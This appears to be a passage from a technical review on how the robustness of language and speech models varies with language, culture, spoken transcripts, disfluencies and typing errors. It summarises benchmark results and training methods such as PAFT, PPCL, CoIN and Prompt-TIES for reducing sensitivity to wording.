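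ELOQUENT's 2026 task, *Cultural Robustness and Diversity*, separates wanted from unwanted variation in models' answers. Earlier editions had no clear rule for which differences were acceptable. Teams ask each question in at least five of 22 languages. In some questions, such as "What to serve my kid for breakfast?", the language is the only clue to the user's culture, so the answers should vary between languages. In others, the user adds details such as that the family lives in Austria and wants to eat like locals, so the answers should agree in every language. There are 101 questions of the first kind and 4,140 of the second.

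A program scores both and multiplies the results:

combined score = diversity × robustness.

A model that always recommends eggs would be perfectly consistent but have almost no diversity, so its combined score would be low. Neither part of the score measures whether the answers are right, so a model could do well even if it consistently recommended a food that nobody in Austria eats.

Evidence suggests that models can overlook a user's culture when the user writes in English. *We Politely Insist* (2025) tests whether models follow taarof, a Persian convention of politeness in which, for example, a guest may decline an offer several times before accepting it. DeepSeek V3 responded appropriately 36.6% of the time when the prompt was in English and said that the setting was Iran, and 68.6% of the time when the prompt was in Persian. Switching from English to Persian raised GPT-4o's score by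 33.1 percentage points and Claude 3.5's by 25.2. Leaving Iran out of the English prompts made little difference to the three models' scores. The models seem to have relied on the language of the prompt and largely ignored the stated country, so an Iranian who wrote in English would get much worse advice.

### Cultural questions and instructions

*MCEval* (Huang, Yang and Zhang, 2025) tested knowledge of 13 cultures with yes-or-no questions. In one, a Japanese guest gives a friend a clock at a birthday party in China, and the model must decide whether this respects the friend's traditions. The correct answer is no, because a clock is an unlucky gift there. In altered versions of the question, the answer stays no when the guest is American and becomes yes when the gift is a box of tea. The table gives accuracy on questions in the language of the culture concerned.

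| Model | Original | Irrelevant detail changed | Answer reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 85.0% | 84.6% | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79.0% | 76.2% | 59.9% |

Huang and colleagues report that altering the questions usually lowered performance by 10% to 30%, but that figure averages irrelevant changes with changes that altered the correct answer. Irrelevant changes had little effect on average. The large losses came from questions with a new correct answer, so they are not evidence of sensitivity to wording. The researchers suspect that the models had seen the source material in training. A tendency to call any unfamiliar behaviour disrespectful could also explain these losses, if "no" was the right answer to most of the original questions.

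Asking in the language of the culture did not help here, unlike with taarof. Across all three versions, Llama 3.3 70B averaged 71.7% in those languages and 74.4% in English. This may be because these questions name the culture and ask directly about its customs, whereas the taarof test requires a model to apply a custom that nobody has mentioned.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) translated the same instructions from English into Chinese, Russian, Arabic, Hindi and Swahili for *XIFBench*. GPT-4o then checked the responses against a list of requirements. Gemini 2.0 Flash met 93.3% of them in English and 89.5% in Swahili, while Qwen2.5-7B fell from 87.8% to 10.0%. In languages with less training data, scores fell only slightly more for instructions with culturally specific references, such as YouTube or Jesus, than for other instructions, and this gap appeared mainly in weaker models. But the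 researchers judged what was culturally specific mostly from an English-speaking point of view, so they may have missed other references.

The kind of requirement mattered more. In languages with less training data, the weaker models' compliance fell most for requirements about style or an imagined situation, and less for those about format and numbers. A Swahili-speaking tenant is therefore more likely to get a summary of the right length than a reply to the landlord in the right tone. With a model as weak in Swahili as Qwen2.5-7B, that tenant would probably get better results by asking in imperfect English.

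## Spoken instructions and their transcripts

A spoken instruction can reach a language model in two ways. In the first, a speech recogniser transcribes the instruction and a text model answers the transcript. Some dictation tools also have a language model tidy the transcript before sending it. In the second, a speech language model takes in the recording directly.

On the transcript route, one spoken request can arrive in very different forms. These four are invented.

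| Text that reaches the model | What happened on the way |
|---|---|
| okay so um this letter can you can you sum it up for me in two no sorry three sentences | The recogniser kept every word but lost the pauses and intonation |
| Okay, so this letter, can you sum it up for me in two, no, three sentences? | The recogniser dropped the filler and the repetition |
| Can you sum up this letter for me in three sentences? | A dictation tool resolved the self-correction |
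| Summarize this letter in two sentences. | A dictation tool kept the wrong number |

No text model can recover from the last version, because nothing in it suggests that the tenant wanted three sentences.

*Mind the Pause* (2026), a study of speech in Indian languages, found at least one disfluency in about 30% of sentences from podcasts and interviews. Recognisers preserve some kinds better than others. In *Investigating the effect of spontaneous speech features on by-speaker automatic speech recognition* (2026), the recogniser CrisperWhisper correctly transcribed 93% of the fillers "uh" and "um", but only 73% to 78% of disfluencies that affected a phrase and 30% to 56% of those that affected a word. A transcript may therefore keep a harmless "um" but garble a more important correction.

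Transcription can lower a model's accuracy even when the speech is fluent. In *VOCALBENCH-DF*, Liu, Hou and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o factual questions as text and as transcripts of clear synthetic speech. The model scored 64.4% on the text, 60.7% on transcripts from the recogniser Whisper, and 58.1% on those from an older recogniser, Wav2Vec.

### What a recording adds

A transcript also leaves out tone of voice. Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, expresses the information lost as

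ΔI = I(A; Y) − I(T; Y),

where A is the audio, T is the transcript, Y is the correct answer, and I measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For a question about a capital city, ΔI is close to zero because the words are enough. For deciding whether a speaker is being sarcastic, it may be large.

If ΔI is close to zero, a speech model should have no advantage over a recogniser followed by a text model. Billa tested this with four speech models. For three of them, he built a matching pipeline from Whisper and the text model inside the speech model. Ultravox, one of the three, behaved almost exactly like its pipeline. When both misclassified a news story, they chose the same wrong topic 96% of the time. Billa also found the transcript emerging in the hidden states of speech models, and showed that the models needed this text-like information to do the tasks.

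The speech models mostly failed to use tone of voice, even where it should matter. A pipeline of Whisper and Qwen2.5-7B identified the emotion in 51.8% of lines of dialogue from the words alone. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which processed the recording directly, scored 51.9%, and the three open speech models scored between 30.2% and 43.6%. Gemini was better than the pipeline at detecting sarcasm, scoring 68.1% against 60.0%. But when other people's chatter was as loud as the speaker, Gemini's accuracy at judging whether a text was positive or negative fell by 10.2 points, compared with 2.6 for the pipeline.

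Speech models also tend to understand language less well than the text models they come from. Cuervo, Seto and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Gap Between Text and Speech Understanding in LLMs*, studied two causes. Training on speech can make a model forget some of what it knew from text, and the model may respond differently to the same content in spoken and written form. They measured the second effect as

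M = Σ D(P(next token | text), P(next token | speech)),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. M is in effect a measure of sensitivity to wording in which speech is one of the wordings. In versions of a model with 3 billion parameters, M accounted for about 75% of the differences in performance on spoken questions. Public speech recordings also cover far fewer subjects than written text does, so a speech model has heard little about many topics it has read about.

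### Testing transcripts without recordings

Hu, Segura and colleagues (2026), in *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?*, compared how speech and typing affect text models. Their test suite, HIVE, alters benchmark questions to resemble transcripts or text with typing errors. They tested five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B-v0.3, Qwen3-8B and phi-4. The six benchmarks contain arithmetic word problems (GSM8K, GSM-Symbolic and GSM1k), programming tasks (HumanEval) and multiple-choice questions (MMLU-Pro and TruthfulQA).

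The speech is synthetic, with no recordings. Qwen2.5-7B rewrote each written question in two styles, casual speech and a prepared talk. The task in one GSM8K problem is to work out how many sheets of paper Miguel uses each month from the number of pads he uses each week. The casual version begins "um, so, like, if Miguel, uh, uses two pads of paper".

Qwen2.5-7B then rewrote the casual version to imitate dictation tools. In one variant, it tidied the language but kept the facts in order and the question at the end. In another, it made the question as short as possible, in the style of a textbook, and could change the order of the information. Simple programs produced the remaining versions, for example by inserting fillers into the written question or replacing a letter with one from a neighbouring key.

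Hu and colleagues report relative changes, which they combine across benchmarks with a geometric mean:

change = (r₁ × r₂ × … × r₆)^(1/6) − 1,

where r is a benchmark's accuracy with the altered questions divided by its accuracy with the originals. If accuracy fell from 60% to 57% on every benchmark, the change would be −5%. The last column covers only items for which a language model judged that the rewrite still asked the same question.

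| Version of the question | All items | Judged equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Casual speech | −7.4% | −7.0% |
| Casual speech, fillers removed | −7.6% | −6.7% |
| Casual speech, tidied | −7.0% | −5.5% |
| Casual speech, compressed | −24.1% | −14.9% |
| Prepared speech | −4.1% | −3.7% |
| Written, with fillers added | −4.4% | −4.3% |
| Written, without capitals or punctuation | −2.7% | −2.7% |
| Written, with some articles and prepositions removed | −0.2% | −0.2% |
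| Written, with typing errors (average of six kinds) | −3.0% | −2.7% |

Compression did by far the most harm. Tidying did not add to the loss from casual speech, but it recovered very little of that loss. So the results are evidence against aggressive shortening, but not against every dictation tool that rewrites.

The judge accepted 94% of the prepared versions, 89% of the casual ones, 83% of the tidied ones and 73% of the compressed ones. But the judge was Qwen2.5-7B, which also did the rewriting, so it may have missed its own mistakes. Hu and colleagues read 20 casual GSM8K questions that the judge had accepted and that Llama-3.1-8B got wrong only in the casual version. The rewrite had changed the meaning of three of them. Three questions out of 200 are 1.5 points, a noticeable part of Llama-3.1-8B's average loss of 7.1 points on GSM8K.

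The judge's selection can also distort the results in the other direction. One control only moved the question in front of the facts, which cannot change the correct answer. This lowered accuracy by 3.0% across all items but by 23.3% across the items judged equivalent. The judge probably rejected many valid questions in this control, leaving an unrepresentative sample.

The casual versions also contain more fillers than the researchers intended. The target was about 5% of words, a rate meant to match podcasts, but the questions average about 8 in 69 words, or 12%. Someone who dictates carefully would probably sound more like the prepared version.

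### Fillers and run-on sentences

Hu and colleagues found that adding only fillers to written questions lowered accuracy by 4.4%. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, fillers did almost no harm to Qwen3.5-9B on GSM8K. The amount of filler may explain the difference, because Hu and colleagues inserted one about every four tokens, while Zhu and colleagues altered one word in ten. The effect also varies by model. For example, fillers hardly changed Phi-4's accuracy.

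But removing the fillers from casual speech did not recover any of the lost accuracy. Over the 25 combinations of model and random seed, accuracy was 0.2 points lower without fillers, a difference well within chance. Something else in the casual versions must be enough to cause the loss.

Hu and colleagues found a likely cause in the 20 wrong answers. In 11 of them, the model had dropped a fact or applied it to the wrong thing, and in 5 it had lost track of the final question. In one, its reasoning went wrong, and the other three were answers to the questions whose meanings had changed. None of the 20 contained an arithmetic slip or failed to follow the answer format.

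In one problem, a DVD can be played 1,000 times before it breaks, and the task is to find how many plays remain in total on two DVDs that have been played 356 and 135 times. The model correctly calculated (1,000 − 356) + (1,000 − 135) = 1,509 from the written version. In the casual version, the limit appeared in the middle of a long chain of clauses, and the model applied it to both DVDs together, calculating 1,000 − (356 + 135) = 509.

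The written questions average 2.4 full stops and 2.2 commas, while the casual ones average 0.8 full stops and 18.3 commas. Deleting the punctuation and capitals from a written question lowered accuracy by only 2.7%, so punctuation marks are not the main problem. The grammar of a written question still shows where each statement ends, but the grammar of a run-on sentence may not, and removing "um" does not restore those boundaries.

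Twenty answers from one model are a small sample, and some may be wrong by chance. When the researchers ran the same written questions twice, 7.5% of results changed even with random sampling turned off. Still, they sensibly advise stating each fact in a separate sentence, in order, and asking the question at the end. The tenant could say, "This is a letter from my landlord. Please summarize it in three sentences."

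### Speech compared with typing

The six spoken versions lowered accuracy by an average of 9.7%, and the six kinds of typing error by 3.0%. The sixth spoken version is a second tidied one, produced by Llama-3.1-8B, which lowered accuracy by 8.1%. These averages depend heavily on what the researchers included. On GSM8K, accuracy fell about 6.6 points more with the spoken versions than with the typing errors, or about 3 points more if the compressed version is excluded.

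The number of typing errors also affects accuracy, so a model could do worse with a carelessly typed instruction than with a carefully spoken one. Models performed well when up to about 12% of words contained an error, but beyond that accuracy fell quickly. With an error in every word, the two most harmful kinds of error lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 30.5 and 39.7 points. Putting three errors in each word for a fifth of the words lowered accuracy about twice as much as putting one error in half the words, because a word with three errors is often impossible to recognise.

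The gap between speech and typing appeared only where the model had to construct an answer. On the arithmetic and programming benchmarks, models scored lower with speech than with typing in all 20 combinations of model and benchmark, by 6 to 7 points on average. On the two multiple-choice benchmarks, the average gap was at most 0.3 points, though both speech and typing still lowered scores somewhat. On TruthfulQA, casual speech and hitting neighbouring keys each lowered scores by 4.1 points. Hu and colleagues left the answer options unaltered, which may have helped the models interpret garbled questions.

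Scores on the spoken versions fell by 9.0 points on GSM8K, 8.8 on GSM-Symbolic, which changes the names and numbers, and 7.1 on GSM1k, whose problems are newly written. Because scores also fell on the changed and new problems, the GSM8K drop can't be explained mainly by models failing to recognise reworded questions they had seen in training.

The researchers also tested Qwen3-8B on 164 GSM8K questions with and without its thinking mode, in which it reasons at length before answering. Thinking raised its accuracy on the original questions from 78.7% to 88.4%. The table shows how many points it lost relative to the original questions in the same mode.

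| Version | Without thinking | With thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Random wrong letters | 7.3 | no measurable loss |
| Neighbouring keys | 6.8 | 1.8 |
| Fillers added | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| Casual speech | 6.4 | 5.5 |
| Prepared speech | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| Compressed speech | 27.0 | 33.5 |

Thinking reversed most of the accuracy loss from typing errors but hardly helped with speech. Each question is worth 0.6 points, so the broad pattern is more reliable than the exact figures. By contrast, Zhu and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 lost more accuracy to typing errors with high reasoning than with none. However, some of their edits damaged numbers, while Hu and colleagues kept typing errors out of the numbers.

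### Do surviving tokens explain the losses?

Hu and colleagues propose that changes from speech and typing harm accuracy for the same reason, the loss of original tokens. For each question, they calculated the share of original tokens that remained in the altered version. Across 18 kinds of change, this share correlated strongly with the change in accuracy (0.79), while the share of new tokens had a correlation of only −0.28. Compression preserved 52.1% of the original tokens and lowered accuracy by 15.3 points on average. Replacing up to three words with others that sound the same, such as "week" with "weak", preserved 99.0% and lowered accuracy by 0.3 points.

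A correlation of 0.79 means that token survival accounts for about 62% (0.79²) of the variation between kinds of change. But changes that destroy many tokens often do other damage too, so the correlation doesn't show that losing tokens is the cause.

Paraphrases can also test the idea, because they too replace many tokens. In Brittlebench, Romanou and colleagues found that paraphrases did little harm to Claude Opus 4.5 and the open models when the prompt contained no worked examples, though one open model lost about 4 points when the prompt included them. These results are compatible with HIVE because they come only from multiple-choice questions, where compression also did little harm in HIVE, lowering accuracy by 1.3 points on MMLU-Pro and 2.6 on TruthfulQA. On both benchmarks, compression did less harm than adding fillers, which leaves about 95% of the original tokens in place. So token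 survival does not predict accuracy well on multiple-choice questions, and the Brittlebench results don't show whether it matters when a model has to construct an answer.

The typing results are harder to reconcile with the token account. When 15.7% of characters had changed, replacing letters lowered scores by 23.8 points, but swapping or doubling letters lowered them by only 2.4. A misspelling such as "sehets" presumably breaks up the token for "sheets" just as a wrong letter would, but the word is easier to recognise because all its letters are still there. Hu and colleagues suggest that thinking helps when the original tokens remain, yet it fully reversed the loss from random wrong letters, which replace part of a word. It seems to matter more whether the model can work out the original word or fact from what is left.

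Errors by the small rewriting model explain part of the loss from compression, which fell from 24.1% to 14.9% when only the items judged equivalent were counted. These errors may also help explain why thinking made the loss larger. If a share s of the questions no longer have their original answer after compression, a model that answered a share A of the originals correctly loses about s × A, so the loss grows with the model's accuracy. The judge rejected 27% of the compressed questions. With s = 0.27, the expected loss is 21 points without thinking and 24 with it. The actual losses were larger, so altered questions may not be the whole explanation, or the judge missed many of them.

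Questions can also lose information without becoming wrong, for example when a run-on sentence makes it unclear what a fact applies to. This would explain why tidying recovered so little. The tidied versions look like ordinary written English, so an unfamiliar register is unlikely to have caused the remaining loss. More likely, the first rewrite blurred or changed a detail and the second could not restore it.

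Register probably still has some effect. Adding fillers removes no information, but it lowered accuracy. Models also lost accuracy on ReDial's problems in African American English, even though a second speaker had checked the rewrites. To separate the effect of register from that of lost information, researchers could have a much stronger model do the rewriting and ask people to solve the rewritten questions. The 24.1% figure comes from a model with 7 billion parameters making each question as short as it can. A commercial dictation tool with a better model and instructions to shorten less might do much less harm.

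If some of the questions are missing information, training a model on them can recover only part of the lost accuracy. Hu and colleagues collected Llama-3.1-8B's correct answers to written questions and trained a small set of additional weights to produce the same answers from the spoken versions. With strong training, accuracy on casual speech rose from 57.2% to 58.3%, but accuracy on written questions fell from 60.9% to 58.0%. With gentler training, accuracy fell slightly on both, to 60.3% on written questions and 56.5% on casual speech. Training the model to ignore fillers, or to make its hidden states for the two versions more alike, did not help either. The researchers conclude that light training cannot remove the loss, but they tried only a few settings of one method on one model.

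They also warn against using their figures as estimates for the strongest assistants, because commercial voice products use far more capable models. Their transcripts contain no mistakes caused by accents, background noise or poor microphones, so real speech could be harder in some ways and easier in others.

### Written instructions to audio models

Speech models are also sensitive to the wording of typed instructions. *ISA-Bench* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested nine of them, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o-Audio, on tasks such as transcription, translation and recognising emotion. The tests varied the wording of the instruction, the output format and the number of tasks in one request. As in the tests by Peng and colleagues, an answer in the wrong format counted as empty.

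No model did best on every test. Qwen2-Audio was the best at transcription of those compared when the wording varied, but the worst when the output format varied. GPT-4o-Audio often added commentary to its answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro handled most rewordings well but failed when it had to reply in JSON, a format that other programs can read.

Li and colleagues report that even the best models achieved only about half of the maximum score, but this figure understates their performance. The score is the area of a radar chart with one axis for each kind of variation. Area grows with the square of the scores, so a model that reaches about 71% of the maximum on every axis covers only half the area. Repairing Gemini's JSON replies raised its area to 80% of the maximum, equivalent to about 89% on every axis. Much of its shortfall therefore came from formatting rather than from failing to understand the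 audio.

Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AHAMask*, offer some evidence that instructions do not always bring out what an audio model can do. They removed the instruction and instead switched off a set of attention heads, which they chose separately for each task by training on examples of it. Qwen2-Audio-Instruct then recognised emotions with 71.0% accuracy, compared with 64.5% with a written instruction. Some of that gain may come from the training examples.

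### Spoken instructions to audio models

In *Do What I Say*, Züfle, Papi and colleagues (2026) tested spoken instructions with real voices. Their dataset, DOWIS, contains instructions for nine tasks in 11 languages and five styles: basic, formal, informal, detailed and short. Nineteen people recorded them on their own phones or laptops. Because the speakers were reading prepared text, the recordings contain little of the rambling or self-correction of spontaneous speech.

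The researchers gave Qwen2.5-Omni-7B and Phi-4-multimodal the same instructions in both text and speech. These are some of the results, averaged over styles and languages.

| Task and measure | Qwen, text | Qwen, speech | Phi, text | Phi, speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcription, word error rate (lower is better) | 12.6% | 17.1% | 16.7% | 332.4% |
| Translation of text, quality score | 81.4 | 71.0 | 77.2 | 47.0 |
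| Translation of speech, quality score | 80.2 | 68.6 | 75.8 | 57.8 |
| Summary of text, similarity to a reference | 44.4 | 43.4 | 45.8 | 40.9 |
| Summary of speech, similarity to a reference | 45.7 | 43.2 | 43.2 | 35.7 |

Text instructions worked better for every task with written output. Phi's error rate of 332% means it produced far more wrong or extra words than there were words in the recording, so it was clearly not following the spoken instruction. Summarizing text is the task closest to the tenant's, and Qwen did it only slightly worse with spoken instructions. When the output was speech, which only Qwen could produce, spoken and text instructions worked about equally well.

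Poor recordings probably do not explain these losses. Whisper's word error rate on the spoken instructions was about 13%, and performance fell even in languages where most of the words were intelligible. In Portuguese and Dutch, for example, Qwen transcribed much better with text instructions than with spoken ones.

Züfle and colleagues found that informal and short instructions generally worked worst. The differences were large when the models had to divide a recording into chapters with titles. Averaged over text and speech, Qwen's titles scored 82.2 with basic instructions, 63.5 with informal ones and 53.4 with short ones, while Phi's scored 79.7, 69.5 and 34.0. This task needs detailed formatting instructions, so the short versions may have left out requirements that the longer ones stated, in which case the wordings were not equivalent.

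The pattern is also less consistent than the researchers suggest. When Qwen read a text aloud, it got 14.9% of the words wrong with short instructions, 34.3% with detailed ones, 38.8% with formal ones and 49.3% with informal ones. When it summarized text, it scored 45.3 with short instructions and 38.6 with informal ones. Informal instructions seem to cause problems more consistently than short ones, at least for these two models.

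### Disfluent speech

VocalBench-DF tests speech conditions that DOWIS leaves out. Liu and colleagues synthesised 2,300 spoken factual questions, then added disfluencies, background noise or other voices. They tested 22 speech models and divided each model's accuracy in each condition by its accuracy on fluent speech, so a ratio of 1 means no loss of accuracy.

| Condition | Average of 22 speech models | GPT-4o-audio | Whisper and GPT-4o |
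|---|---|---|---|
| Filler words | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Pauses | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Repeated words and sounds | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| Self-correction | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Question followed by irrelevant talk | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.01 |
| Irrelevant talk followed by the question | 0.48 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| White noise | 0.88 | 0.20 | 0.94 |
| Average of all nine conditions | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.95 |

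Liu and colleagues compare the average of 0.82 with a score of 0.97 for people, but the two figures measure different things. The people rated whether they could make out the intended meaning and did not answer the questions. The 0.97 therefore shows that the recordings were understandable, not that people would have lost only 3% of their accuracy.

The average also hides a split between models when irrelevant talk came before the question. In that condition, 14 models scored below 0.30 and the other eight scored at least 0.87. Liu and colleagues think that the weaker models focus on the opening and ignore what follows. A simpler possibility is that these models cut the recording off too early. The irrelevant talk lasts about 28, 45 or 54 seconds, depending on the difficulty level, and Whisper's encoder, which many of these models use, takes 30 seconds of audio at a time. A model that dropped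 the rest would miss the question. This would explain why VocalNet-qwen25-7B scored 0.22 when the question came last but 0.97 when it came first. Without the condition that puts irrelevant talk first, the average for the 22 models is about 0.87.

A model with a high relative score is not necessarily the best choice. Kimi-Audio kept 98% of its accuracy on average, but it answered only 45.5% of the fluent questions correctly. GPT-4o-audio answered 61.7% of them correctly and kept 89% of its accuracy on average, with the loss mainly due to white noise.

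The self-correction test is the most relevant to the tenant who says "two no sorry three sentences". In it, a speaker asks one question, takes it back and asks another. Scores ranged from 0.18 for Mini-Omni2, a very small model, to 0.99 for Kimi-Audio. Whisper with GPT-4o also scored 0.99, so a transcript that keeps the correction can be enough for a capable text model.

Repeated sounds within words still reduce accuracy on both routes. The speech models kept 95% of their accuracy on average when whole words were repeated, but 65% when sounds were repeated anywhere in a word, as in "ca-ca-capital". At the most severe level, Whisper with GPT-4o kept only 58% of its accuracy. A person who stammers may have trouble with either kind of system, even when a human can understand the request.

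## Ways to make models less sensitive to wording

A developer can make a system less sensitive to wording by training the model further or by changing how the system handles each request at run time. Training costs money once and adds nothing to the price of an answer, but it requires access to the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which companies that rent a commercial model often lack. Run-time methods suit those companies better, though some multiply the cost of every answer.

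### Training on many wordings

The simplest training method shows the model the same task under many wordings. Wei, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *PAFT*, had ten language models write instructions for each task. They trained LLaMA3-8B with 400 of these instructions and kept 50 for testing. The training minimises

L = average over (x, y) and p of −log P(y | p, x),

where x is an item, y is its correct answer and p is an instruction. A program draws a new p at random every few training steps, so the model can't come to rely on any one of them. The rest is ordinary fine-tuning.

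After training with a new instruction every four steps, the model averaged 87.5% accuracy over five test sets, with a standard deviation of 1.3 points across the 50 new instructions. After training with a single human-written instruction, it averaged 81.9%, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points. About ten good instructions were usually enough to get most of the benefit.

The test was fairly easy, however. The same ten models wrote the training and test instructions, and the researchers split them at random, so each test instruction was probably very similar to some in the training set. Only the instruction varied, while the question or passage kept its original wording. The results are therefore little evidence of how a model would handle a whole request that a user writes in Indian English or dictates.

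Another experiment was less encouraging. *When Punctuation Matters* (Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods on 52 tasks and eight open models with about 1 to 9 billion parameters, varying only the layout of the prompt, such as spacing, capitals and option labels. Training on varied layouts raised accuracy a lot, but it significantly reduced the spread in accuracy between layouts for only one model and increased it for another. The models used for comparison did not have this training, but they saw two worked examples in every prompt. Those examples may already have shown them how to handle an unusual layout, leaving less for training to fix.

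### Penalising different outputs

Training on many wordings rewards the right answer under each wording separately. Qiang, Nandi and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Perturbation Consistency Learning for Robust Language Models*, added a penalty for responding differently to two versions of the same request. Their method, PPCL, minimises

L = λ₁L(original) + λ₂L(reworded) + λ₃JSD(P, P′).

The first two terms are the ordinary training losses for the original and reworded versions. The third is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's output probabilities for the two (P and P′), which is zero when the probabilities are identical. The λs set the weight of each term.

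Researchers tested LLaMA-7B on voice assistant commands. The table shows the percentage by which rewording lowered its accuracy at identifying what the user wanted.

| Rewording | Ordinary training | Penalty only | Reworded examples only | Both (PPCL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words that sound alike | 16.7% | 15.7% | 9.0% | 8.7% |
| Synonyms | 13.9% | 12.1% | 5.6% | 3.7% |
| Paraphrases | 8.6% | 7.8% | 5.9% | 3.7% |

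Most of the improvement came from the reworded examples, and the penalty did little without them. But combining the two reduced the amount of data needed. Training without the penalty took roughly 50,000 extra examples to match PPCL's result on paraphrases, while PPCL needed about 6,000.

The sound-alike words imitate mistakes by a speech recogniser. For instance, "give me more lite" became "give mi moore lite", and the model looked for a person called Mi Moore instead of turning up the lights. After PPCL training, it got this request right. But a program made the substitutions from a pronunciation dictionary, so the test contained no recordings, self-corrections or run-on sentences. Seleznyov and colleagues tried the same kind of penalty on varied layouts. For every model they report, accuracy was lower and the spread larger than with varied layouts alone.

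### Aligning hidden states

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Instruction Tuning*, worked on the model's hidden states instead of its outputs. Their method, CoIN, adds this term to the ordinary loss:

L = −log [exp(s⁺/τ) / (exp(s⁺/τ) + Σ exp(s⁻/τ))].

Here s⁺ is the cosine similarity between the hidden states for an item under two wordings of the instruction. Each s⁻ is the similarity between the hidden states for that item and for one with a different answer, under the same instruction. The constant τ, set to 0.05, controls how much small differences in similarity matter. If s⁺ is 0.8 and the only s⁻ is 0.7, the loss is 0.13. If both are 0.8, it rises to 0.69. Training lowers the loss by moving the hidden states for equivalent requests closer together and those for different requests further apart.

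Yan and colleagues trained Alpaca, an early instruction-tuned model, and tested it on instructions with misspelt words, replaced words, added random strings or paraphrases. Accuracy was 2.5 points higher on average than after ordinary training on the same data. The paraphrases were meant to reflect the habits of Chinese, French, Arabic, Spanish, Japanese and Korean speakers, so this is one of the few training studies to consider second-language English. But the paraphrases came from an existing benchmark, not from chatbot users, and the researchers highlight the gains on the other three kinds of change as significant.

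### A controlled comparison

Each of these studies used its own models and tests. Sadrieh compared the three methods under the same conditions in his master's thesis, which also separated the effect of wording from its interaction with the item. He trained all the parameters of two small models (Llama3.2-1B and Qwen3-0.6B). For two larger ones (Llama3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B), he used LoRA, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. He trained the models on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 datasets with tasks not included in the training, all with templates written by people.

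Of the training schedules compared, mixing all the wordings at random gave the highest accuracy for three of the four models, 1.4 to 2.6 points above the average for training on one wording. The fourth, Llama3.2-1B, did best with a schedule like PAFT's, gaining 5.9 points compared with 4.1 from random mixing. Models trained on several wordings also took more training steps, which could explain some of the gain, although Sadrieh saw no benefit from longer training in early trials.

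PPCL was the best method on every measure for Llama3.1-8B, but on both Qwen models it did worse than training on a single wording. On the Llama models, it made the outputs for different wordings more alike on familiar tasks, but this advantage disappeared on new ones.

CoIN never clearly beat ordinary training on several wordings of the same instruction. It compares hidden states after the last token of the correct answer, but a model doesn't have that answer when a user asks a question. For the two small models, Sadrieh therefore moved the comparison to the end of the request. The hidden states for equivalent requests then became much more alike than those for different requests, but the models' answers did not become more consistent. Accuracy hardly changed for Llama3.2-1B and fell by 4.4 points for Qwen3-0.6B.

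This result seems to conflict with that of Aissi and colleagues, who found that aligning hidden states clearly helped in the tidying game. However, they trained and tested their models on the same game, while Sadrieh's models had to handle new tasks. Alignment may help only with the tasks in the training data.

### Conflicting updates

Sadrieh also investigated why training on many wordings leaves so much inconsistency. At each training step, a program calculates the gradient, a set of numbers that show how to change each parameter to reduce the error. Different wordings of the same item give different gradients. For 57% of the parameters in Llama3.2-1B, at least two wordings gave opposite directions of change. Averaging the gradients, as ordinary training does, cancelled about a fifth of their size.

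If five wordings pushed every parameter in random directions, at least two would disagree on 94% of parameters, compared with the 57% observed. The gradients mostly agreed, with an average cosine similarity of 0.54.

Sadrieh's method Prompt-TIES is meant to avoid the cancellation. In this invented example, a model has five parameters, and each row shows the changes that would most reduce the error for one wording.

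| | Parameter 1 | Parameter 2 | Parameter 3 | Parameter 4 | Parameter 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording A | +6 | +8 | −4 | +1 | +3 |
| Wording B | +4 | −2 | −5 | −3 | +1 |
| Wording C | +5 | +3 | +3 | −7 | −1 |
| Plain average | +5 | +3 | −2 | −3 | +1 |
| Prompt-TIES | +5 | +5.5 | −4.5 | −5 | +3 |

Prompt-TIES works in three steps:

1. It sets the smallest 20% of the numbers in each row to zero. With five parameters, that is one number per row: A's +1 for parameter 4, and B's +1 and C's −1 for parameter 5.
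2. It adds up what remains in each column, which gives +15, +9, −6, −10 and +3. The sign of each sum becomes the direction of the change.
3. It averages only the numbers with that sign. For parameter 2, this means averaging +8 and +3 and ignoring −2.

The changes are larger than the plain averages wherever the wordings disagree. For parameter 5, wording A alone determines the result, so the method can also amplify a quirk of one wording. A variant called Prompt-DARE drops a random 20% of the numbers in the first step and multiplies the others by 1.25 to compensate. Both methods must store a separate gradient for each wording, which takes much more memory.

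On the two small models, both methods left about half as much variance within solvable items as the other methods did. Qwen3-0.6B also reached its highest accuracy this way, but Llama3.2-1B lost some accuracy. The gap between the best and worst templates hardly narrowed. This makes sense because the merging seems to reduce the interaction between wording and item, which accounted for 54% of the best-to-worst gap on individual items.

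The advantage disappeared on the two larger models. Sadrieh suspects LoRA is the cause, because its additional parameters may not correspond closely enough across wordings to be merged one by one. But both larger models used LoRA and neither small one did, so the experiment can't separate the effect of LoRA from that of size. None of the templates contained dialect, speech or typing errors.

### Consistently right or consistently wrong

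A model can become more consistent by giving the same wrong answer every time. Sadrieh examined six items on which Llama3.2-1B's answers had varied most. After training with Prompt-TIES, the model answered four of them the same way under every template, but at least one of those four answers was wrong.

Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-R1*, found the same trade-off on a larger scale. They trained a small model to write difficult paraphrases of questions. They rewarded it only when a judge considered a paraphrase equivalent to the original question and another model answered the paraphrase incorrectly. They then trained Qwen3-8B on such paraphrases and tested it on paraphrases written by DeepSeek-V3.

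| Measure | SimpleQuestions, before | SimpleQuestions, after | PopQA, before | PopQA, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all paraphrases | 21.6% | 26.3% | 15.9% | 17.9% |
| Right under every paraphrase | 5.7% | 18.3% | 6.1% | 10.6% |
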